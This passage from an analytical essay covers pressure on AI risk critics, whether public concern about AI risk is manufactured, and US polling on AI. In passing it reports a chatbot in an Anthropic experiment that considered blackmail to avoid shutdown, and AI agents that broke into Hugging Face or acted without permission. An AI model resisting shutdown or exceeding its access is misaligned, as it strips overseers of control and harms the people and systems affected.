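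The subpoenas backfired among the people we know about, but they are a biased sample, because people who drop a campaign out of fear rarely announce it. Researchers could get better evidence by asking small nonprofits, in confidence, whether they lost sources or abandoned projects after hearing about the subpoenas. It also matters that Calvin is a lawyer and that Encode could get legal help. Johnston said the demand might have worked on him if he had been a little less experienced.

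### Contracts that stop staff from speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this stake was worth more than everything else they owned.

Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in the news outlet Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who now warns the movement against getting too close to AI companies, had refused to sign. He said he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released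 most former employees from them.

In thezvi's account of the subpoenas, Achiam calls the non-disparagement affair OpenAI's most significant crisis and says colleagues rushed to fix it. That fits what happened after the story broke, but the agreements had probably already prevented some criticism, and there is no way to tell how much. They were better suited to suppression than the subpoenas were, because employees who signed could not complain about having signed. The terms became public only because someone was willing to give up a fortune to disclose them.

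Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements. It admitted this in July 2024 and said it would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. Staff at AI companies can evidently speak more freely now, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic.

Employees still depend on a company's goodwill after it withdraws a contract restricting criticism. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking any. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow criticism and to set up anonymous ways of reporting danger to boards, regulators and independent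 experts.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses part of the problem by protecting employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also offer staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to those who report.

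The protection has large gaps. It applies to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not interviews with newspapers, so it would be little help to a colleague of Coxon's who wanted to address the public directly.

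The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationwide, including those who report serious dangers that are not illegal. Until Congress passes a similar law, most of the protection comes from the states. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state AI laws, and a broadly worded override could remove California's whistleblower rules.

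### The police and "anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED published an investigation based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, which are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The reports describe a new kind of threat, "anti-tech violent extremism". According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, the phrase does not appear in any public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism.

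In one of these documents, New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that AI could create a "chaotic atmosphere" in the next five years, which might lead to large protests, and those might lead to unrest and extremist violence. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* lists the grievances that worried the agencies, including the spread of data centres and the fear of losing jobs to AI, but most Americans who hold those grievances will never hurt anyone.

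Some of the people the agencies were watching had done nothing illegal. Gizmodo reports that several fusion centres were monitoring town halls and budget committee meetings where residents came to complain about data centres. Police analysts may attend public meetings like anyone else, but residents might speak less freely, or stay at home, if they thought their remarks could end up in a file about extremism.

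The police also had real violence to worry about. The New York bureau's example was Ziz LaSota. Investigators have linked several killings to a group with extreme beliefs about AI, which LaSota allegedly leads. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note that read "No data centers". The Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home came a few days later. The attacker then made threats at OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. Nobody was hurt.

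After that attack, the police would have been negligent not to ask whether anyone else was planning something similar. The suspect's messages in PauseAI's public chat gave them a legitimate reason to read that chat, but not to investigate PauseAI's other members, since the group condemned the attack and anyone could have posted there.

The main civil liberties objection is that the new category joins people who have little in common except a dislike of some technology. The killings linked to LaSota's group have no obvious connection to a pensioner who is angry about her electricity bill. WIRED's introduction, reprinted in Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*, calls the category "worryingly broad". In intelligence databases that the federal government helps fund, a federal regulation already bars police from storing information about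 someone's political views or associations unless it relates directly to criminal activity and they reasonably suspect that person of involvement. An assessment that names no suspect is easier to circulate, and it can still lead thousands of officers to associate a cause with terrorism.

The FBI's COINTELPRO program is the obvious precedent for this fear, but the documents that WIRED obtained describe something much milder, with analysts watching meetings and writing forecasts rather than sabotaging anyone. However, the FBI also kept COINTELPRO secret for years. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes.

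### National Security Presidential Memorandum 7

In September 2025, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which orders a national strategy against organised political violence. It directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams of federal and local investigators led by the FBI, to investigate the people who commit such violence and the organisations and donors that support them. It also directs the Treasury to trace the funding and the Internal Revenue Service to make sure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence.

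NSPM-7 also lists beliefs that it says often lie behind the violence, including "anti-Americanism", "anti-capitalism" and hostility to traditional views on family and religion. Opposition to AI isn't on the list, and a presidential memorandum cannot make an opinion illegal. The American Civil Liberties Union and other critics object that it still tells investigators which opinions to look at first. They also point out that no American law lets the president ban a domestic group by declaring it terrorist, as he can with a foreign one.

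The agencies' new interest in opponents of AI followed NSPM-7, as WIRED reports, but the timing doesn't show that the memorandum caused it. Local police had their own reasons to worry after the killings linked to LaSota's group, and a fusion centre can monitor a town hall without an order from the president. An investigator could still use the memorandum against the AI risk movement, because some of its members say that competition for profit is driving companies towards catastrophe, which a hostile official might call anti-capitalist.

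The financial part of NSPM-7 could hurt the movement more than the part about prosecution. Many of the movement's groups are tax-exempt nonprofits that depend on a few donors. An inquiry into one large donor could frighten several groups, even if investigators found no wrongdoing.

So far this danger is mostly hypothetical. Gizmodo's summary of the documents names only LaSota's group, whose members face charges over violence. It mentions no AI risk organisation that lost its tax exemption, bank account or right to protest. San Francisco police have arrested members of Stop AI several times for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, but protesters who do this expect arrest, and police arrested members of other movements for it long before NSPM-7.

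### Asking who funds opposition to data centres

Some Republicans in Congress have taken up the theory that China is behind opposition to data centres. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and a group of House Republicans have separately asked for inquiries into whether money linked to China supports that opposition.

It is fair in principle to ask whether a group is working for foreign interests, since foreign governments do try to influence American politics. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work for a foreign government, party or company to register with the Justice Department. To show that a group had broken this law, investigators would have to establish that it was acting at the request or under the direction of someone abroad, not just that it had a donor with Chinese connections.

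Public evidence for the theory falls well short of that. The investors who spread it offered no proof, and the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI traced to China had only been used to write posts. Even a proven payment to one national organisation would be little evidence that a foreign government was behind the objections of residents at a county meeting, who have their own reasons to dislike noise or higher bills.

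An inquiry can harm the groups it investigates even if it finds no wrongdoing. It could require them to hand over donor lists and emails, much as OpenAI's subpoenas did, and a local official might avoid meeting an organisation under investigation for ties to Beijing. But an honest inquiry might clear the accused, as a committee run by the president's opponents did for the nuclear freeze campaign.

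Cotton and his colleagues may sincerely believe the theory. Their requests concern data centres rather than warnings of extinction, and don't prove retaliation. But the AI risk movement increasingly works with people who oppose data centres, so an accusation against those allies could easily spread to the movement.

### Can the government put pressure on allies?

The argument that allies protect a movement depends on those allies being hard to punish. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that even a very rich company can be vulnerable, particularly if the government is a customer.

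In February, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on military systems. It threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the government.

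Anthropic sued. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, which would violate the First Amendment. Her finding is the strongest evidence of official retaliation against anyone on the movement's side, but the ruling was preliminary. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard a separate challenge.

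The government said that private companies should not decide how the armed forces use a product they have bought. This argument has some merit, and an official could hold it without wanting to silence anyone. But the government could have simply cancelled the contract, and it is much harder to explain why it needed to treat an American company as a possible saboteur.

Anthropic gained some support from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, and employees of rival companies backed Anthropic in court. But OpenAI reached an agreement with the Defense Department almost immediately. Other companies will have noticed that a company that resists the government may win public sympathy and still lose the business to a competitor.

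The government's dispute with Anthropic was about surveillance and weapons, not the danger of extinction. Nobody has shown that the government punished Anthropic for warning about catastrophe or supporting safety laws. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the company on social media of using fear to get regulations that suited it. His post carried no penalty, but it shows that the administration was hostile to Anthropic's position on AI risk.

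The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has since put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for marketing materials and internal documents, as part of an investigation prompted by safety incidents. Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

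The evidence mostly suggests that the FTC made its demands of Anthropic because of recent AI incidents, not because the administration wanted another way to hurt the company, though the events of the spring make that suspicion natural. The FTC made the same demands of OpenAI, whose president funds the main campaign against strict AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, was also investigating OpenAI, so officials of both parties were asking about the same incidents. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that Bonta opened his investigation in September after a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and served a subpoena as OpenAI disclosed more cases of AI agents acting without permission.

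The investigation could even help the AI risk movement. The FTC might find a safety test that a company had hidden, just as lawsuits and subpoenas revealed what tobacco companies knew. But companies that publish detailed accounts of their models' failures give investigators something to use against them, so a cautious lawyer might advise them to publish less.

### What Chinese censors remove

China's government has far more power over public discussion than any American company or agency. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them. When they checked the posts again later, they found that censors had removed about 13% overall.

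Censors removed posts about events that could bring people together outside the state's control, but were not much more likely to delete harsh criticism of the government than praise. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy salt. Censors deleted most posts about this, though the rumour had nothing to do with the government. They also deleted posts that took the government's side in a protest, apparently because any discussion of the protest might help it grow.

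In that study, King and his colleagues could only observe what other people had written. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), they opened accounts on 100 sites, submitted randomly assigned posts and tracked what happened to them. They also set up their own social media site and bought censorship software from a Chinese company, whose support staff explained how to use it. As before, posts about protests and similar events were much more likely to disappear, and whether a post supported or criticised the government made little difference.

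Chinese censors may tolerate criticism less readily than the data suggest. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that some of the criticism in the data concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. Censors may be less tolerant of uninvited criticism. The data are also old, and controls have tightened under Xi Jinping. In September 2025, the internet regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that spread excessive pessimism, which could include predictions that AI will make everyone unemployed or kill them.

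Still, Chinese scientists and officials discuss AI risk quite openly. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most famous computer scientists, has signed international statements warning that humans could lose control of advanced AI. An official Chinese framework on AI safety, revised in 2025, lists loss of control among the dangers. The Huxiu article about paid AI warnings shows that Chinese readers can also follow the Western argument over who funds whom.

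These are mostly experts addressing the government or journalists writing about foreigners. China has no group like PauseAI that marches outside the offices of DeepSeek or Alibaba. If the censors follow the pattern King and his colleagues found, an essay on human extinction would probably stay online longer than an invitation to protest outside a laboratory. Nobody seems to have tested this with posts about AI, although the method of the 2014 experiment would work well for this.

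Unlike critics in China, American critics of AI can turn to courts, a free press and rival politicians. But OpenAI's subpoenas and the fusion centres' reports also focused more on whom people were talking to and where they were meeting than on what they believed. A government that wants to avoid rules on AI can tolerate public worry if its citizens cannot organise.

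## Is public concern about AI risk itself manufactured?

Opponents of the AI risk movement say it manufactured the public's fear of AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Fortune (2025), he relied on the work of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has identified hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the ways to do the most good. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX.

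The charge that public concern about AI risk is manufactured can mean that the warnings are false, that their sponsors are hidden, or that people would not be worried if nobody had paid to worry them. Critics who say the warnings are false need evidence about AI, because a rich donor can pay for a true message. Critics can look for evidence of hidden sponsorship in grant records and in what sponsors told their audiences. To show that the concern depends on the money, they would have to know what the public would think without the funding, which is much harder to find out.

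### Donors who profit from Anthropic

Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, makes the most ambitious version of the charge, based on Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. He says Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into a foundation, Good Ventures, where their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. He argues that because Good Ventures also funds most of the groups that warn about AI, Anthropic's growth gives them more money for warnings. The warnings, he says, then help Anthropic grow further by making its models sound powerful and creating demand for regulation that suits the company. Bass concludes that even METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, cannot judge Anthropic independently.

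The conflict of interest is real, although the share values are Bass's own figures and a donor's Anthropic shares do not put METR "on Anthropic's payroll", as he puts it. Moskovitz gives mainly through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Coefficient Giving already supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in two outside groups, one of which was Redwood. Groups like Redwood may come to depend on the success of the companies they scrutinise.

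Some of these groups have acted against Anthropic's interests, which makes it less likely that they work for the company. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about. The announcement came in November, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares, when bad publicity could cost investors most. Yet the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article hostile to the movement.

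Estimates of the total funding vary widely. Weiss-Blatt put it at half a billion dollars in the Techdirt article *2023* and at more than $1 billion two years later. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims $5.9 billion over six years, but its figure includes money for left-of-centre political causes. None of these totals measures spending on public opinion. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, counts $336 million from Open Philanthropy for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and few ordinary people read papers on that subject.

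### Journalists and government staff

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began in 2022, pays the salaries of early-career reporters at outlets such as *Time*, Bloomberg and NBC News. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025. Coefficient Giving is the largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

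The Examiner is a conservative outlet, but Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* confirms its list of donors. It dates the Future of Life Institute's grant to 2024, which explains why the Examiner could not find the grant in tax filings that ended in 2023. It also lists the family foundation of the economist Robert Shiller, a donor that fits the accusation less well.

In October 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, including one to the Future of Life Institute. Tani (2025) reports in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC then added a note about the connection. OpenAI was right to complain, because NBC should have told readers from the start.

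Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at three host companies told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. But donors can influence the news without giving orders. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs, and a newsroom that gets a free reporter to cover AI will probably run more stories about it. The Washington Examiner found that fellows often wrote about chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, and data centres' energy use, so the stories are not all about catastrophe.

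Tarbell also owns Transformer, the newsletter that exposed how Build American AI recruited its "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's main funder. Hashim and Irwin, who write for Transformer, report that its coverage helped provoke a backlash among OpenAI's staff, after which Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Money from the movement's largest donor thus helped reduce the funds of the movement's opponents, though it did so through signed articles that anyone could check.

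Tani also cites a 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", paid for fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices.

### Paid creators

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors established YouTube creators because hardly anyone watches its own channel. The channel's videos drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. A sponsored episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme, drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects, and its application form lists a budget of $100,000 a month.

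The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks, provided that 60% of what they make in that time is about AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs meet this condition. Creators can also disagree with their sponsors, as Green does. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

### Humans First

The most serious astroturfing accusation against the movement concerns Humans First, which presented itself in early 2026 as a movement of ordinary people from left and right. The Dossier reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety had incorporated it a few months earlier, and that its website did not mention them. Sacks shared the article while the group held a town hall in a Manhattan church. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that about 75 people attended and that his post had more than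 21 million views.

Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News that the Center had incubated Humans First and lent it money to start, which Humans First would repay from donations. An organiser also told Spitfire News about the Center's role when its reporter asked. Humans First was therefore honest with journalists, but if The Dossier is right about the website, people who read only the website would not have known about the Center's role.

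Other evidence suggests that Humans First was not a front for Anthropic. The group asked politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies, including Anthropic. Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Steve Bannon's programme, had spent years attacking AI before he joined, and he denies that anyone tells him what to say.

A month after the town hall, Humans First relaunched as a conservative group led by Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party organiser. She says in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the group has taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the Center for several years. This is consistent with The Dossier's $12 million figure if the grants were old.

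Humans in Control, another new grassroots group, was more open about its origins. It introduced itself on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. *Announcing Humans in Control* names its founder, Vael Gates, and explains which of its two legal arms may support candidates.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First Action is a nonprofit with two linked super PACs, one for each party. When Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million in February, Anthropic described its purpose as public education and policy but announced no limit on election spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the donation as money for candidates. A week later, the group's Democratic super PAC was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York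 Congressional Race* (2026).

In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the agreement and the accounts. Even if Public First Action follows this restriction, Anthropic's money can pay for staff and education, which leaves more of other donors' money for elections. In October the network gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 53.

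Anthropic is not Public First Action's only large donor. The group says it had raised $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had announced only its first $20 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Like Build American AI, the nonprofit does not have to name its other donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

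The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the campaign spending mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Her description fits much of the spending. Anthropic replies that the rules it wants would bring it more scrutiny and should apply only to companies with the most powerful models.

### Are the messages false?

Studying grants cannot settle whether advanced AI might kill everyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that all of humanity is in imminent danger, so a video that presents the danger as imminent is misleading. But a video that describes a serious chance of catastrophe reflects what some prominent researchers believe.

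Campaigners can also mislead people by choosing which facts to emphasise. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, had little success with one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, complains about this kind of selection in *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not groups that spread whichever fears test best. He cites a British study in which extinction largely failed to alarm people, while warfare and environmental damage alarmed them more. He probably means a trial by Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness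 to act, environmental harm scored 100 and extinction 14.

In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab openly asked donors for $52,750 to find out which messages would get people to sign petitions or join campaigns. The recent funders it listed did not include Coefficient Giving or the Future of Life Institute.

Ng's complaint is most convincing against people who fear extinction but campaign about electricity bills because bills draw bigger crowds. One test is whether the law they want would reduce the harm their advertisements describe. The Future of Life Institute's campaign, which is running in five states according to its *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026), objects to machines taking over the care of children. The institute passes this test because it also promotes a declaration opposing AI designed to exploit emotional attachment. A group that campaigned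 about electricity bills but lobbied only for bioweapon tests would fail it.

The safety groups AIGSI and AISGF take message testing further than a survey does. On their fundraising page, they describe a chatbot that argues that AI might kill everyone, and say they collect data on which arguments work best for which demographic groups. They believe those arguments are rigorous, but campaigners would be alarmed if Build American AI did the same.

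### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

Some critics think the AI industry benefits from warnings of extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that cigarette makers asked for more evidence of harm, whereas AI executives talk about enormous future harms to distract politicians from smaller present ones. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. At the time, European governments were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry leaders' warning of extinction and praised voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen pushed a few months later to weaken much of the Act.

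These events don't show that the warnings changed her mind. European leaders also worried about falling behind in AI, which gave them a simpler reason to be lenient with companies. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned the strategy in a secret meeting.

Investors do not seem to mind warnings about AI risk. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an S&P analyst says that the end of civilisation doesn't usually come up in meetings. Investors even think the danger could help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves. But the backers of Leading the Future are spending heavily against people who give these warnings, which would be strange if the warnings were good for the whole industry. The warnings may help companies sell AI and also make strict laws more likely.

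*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Those who encountered warnings of extinction became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which counts against the idea that one fear crowds out the other.

Legislators have limited time and donors have limited money, and the experiments did not measure how either group allocates them. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the two opposing camps had polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. She could be right even though people can worry about several dangers at once.

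### Are the sponsors hidden?

A fair standard would require organisations to name their large donors, disclose who paid for a message, and speak under their own names.

| Standard | AI risk groups | Leading the Future's network |
|---|---|---|
| Names its donors | Tarbell does; Public First Action does not have to | The super PAC does; Build American AI doesn't |
| Tells the audience who paid | NBC did so only after OpenAI complained; ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discuss their sponsorships publicly | Creators received scripts with no sign of a sponsor |
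| Speaks under its own name | Usually; Humans First's website reportedly left out its founders | Contractors ran anonymous accounts and used a news site with an invented reporter |

Both sides accept money that the public can't fully trace. On the evidence so far, the industry's network has a worse record of using false identities. But reporters who depend on safety donors helped expose this, and conservative outlets have only recently begun to examine the safety side as closely.

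That comparison could still change, because nobody has identified the client behind the secret offer to Sabine Hossenfelder for a video about AI destroying humanity. If the client was a safety group, the safety movement has used astroturfing too. The Future of Life Institute has also kept some of its political work private. According to The Verge, it has not published the attendee list for the meeting behind the declaration that Bannon and Beck endorsed.

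### Would people worry without the money?

Sacks's claim that donors manufactured distrust of AI in general is very unlikely to be true. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres, mainly over water, electricity and noise. Randi Weingarten, a teachers' union leader who helped draft the declaration, told The Verge that her union and the Future of Life Institute had been on "parallel tracks" for some time without knowing it. Even The Dossier concedes that the coalition's organisers "didn't build these views" among conservatives such as Bannon and Beck.

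The charge that public concern is manufactured is stronger for the fear of extinction. Donors funded much of the research on this danger for a decade, and judging by ControlAI's viewing figures, its warnings would probably have reached very few people without paid promotion. Yet the public still ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so if donors were trying to manufacture that fear, they have had little success.

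Some warnings have also spread without a known sponsor. After Jacob Coxon's resignation post, millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Bass treats Coxon as a product of the donors' network. Donors helped build the field in which many such researchers work, but they could not make the public pay attention to his resignation.

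Researchers could estimate how the Future of Life Institute's advertising spending affects public opinion by comparing the five states it targeted with similar states that had no advertisements, before and after the campaign. The institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026) gives the initial budget as six to seven figures in each of the five states. The comparison would give only a rough estimate, because the institute chose states where large majorities already supported regulation.

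## Has the campaigning changed opinion or votes?

Several polls have found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said so in a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, even though Pew let people answer "not sure" and 16% did. The figure was six in ten in a Fox News poll of registered voters and 71% in a YouGov poll in early May (YouGov, 2026).

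Fewer people want development to stop. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was chosen by 47%, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Still, the 30% chose something close to PauseAI's demand, so the group has far more potential supporters than its small protests suggest.

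### Why polls on extinction disagree

Answers about extinction vary much more, because pollsters ask about it in different ways. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. YouGov (2023, 2025) asked about concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) asked how large the risk was. Pollsters for The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) asked 3,008 registered voters whether extinction was likely and which two issues mattered most to them.

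| What people said | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| I am very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two thirds | September 2026 |
| I am very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 43% | June 2025 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | May–June 2026 |
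| AI is one of my two top issues | 6% | May–June 2026 |

The words "could potentially" make Quinnipiac's question easy to agree with. People can also worry about a disaster they think is unlikely. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of survey questions, shows the same gap. Agreement averages 54% on questions about concern over extinction from AI and 28% on questions about its likelihood, though there are only eight such questions in total.

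Most of the 73% aren't necessarily afraid of AI escaping control, either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The AI risk movement can truthfully say that most Americans are concerned AI could threaten human survival, but not that most expect that to happen.

### Whether opinion has hardened

Pollsters can show that opinion has changed only by repeating the same question, and the research site Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI are rare. Its November 2026 article *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. The comparison doesn't show whether campaigning affected those views.

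YouGov's question about concern that AI could end the human race is one of the few asked often enough to show a trend. In November 2023, 43% of Americans were concerned. The figure was 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

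Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change suggests that a gap like this would appear if Democratic politicians took up the cause and a Republican president promoted AI. Liberals may also simply distrust the businessmen around President Trump. In another September survey, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Conservatives were no less worried about extinction than in 2023, so they had not turned against the idea.

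The largest recent change in Americans' opinion of AI in general came before the expensive campaigns began. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. When YouGov (2026) asked again in spring 2026, the negative share was 46% and the positive share had risen from 26% to 31%. Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September 2026 in whether people thought AI would do them more harm than good.

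Distrust of the people in charge grew between April 2025 and March 2026. Over that period, the share of respondents who felt that AI's leaders did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Pew found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern has kept rising among young adults, who worry about losing jobs to AI.

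The industry's campaign has not made AI popular. It might have kept public opinion of AI from getting worse, and the safety groups' advertising might have kept it from improving, but the polls can't separate those effects from each other or from the effect of the news. For example, Quinnipiac's September poll followed weeks of warnings about rogue AI agents, and those warnings probably reached more people than either side's advertisements.

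### The claim that fear of losing control has halved

Some people who write about AI safety say the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, which seems to contradict these polls. If this were true, concern would have nearly halved during years of public warnings.

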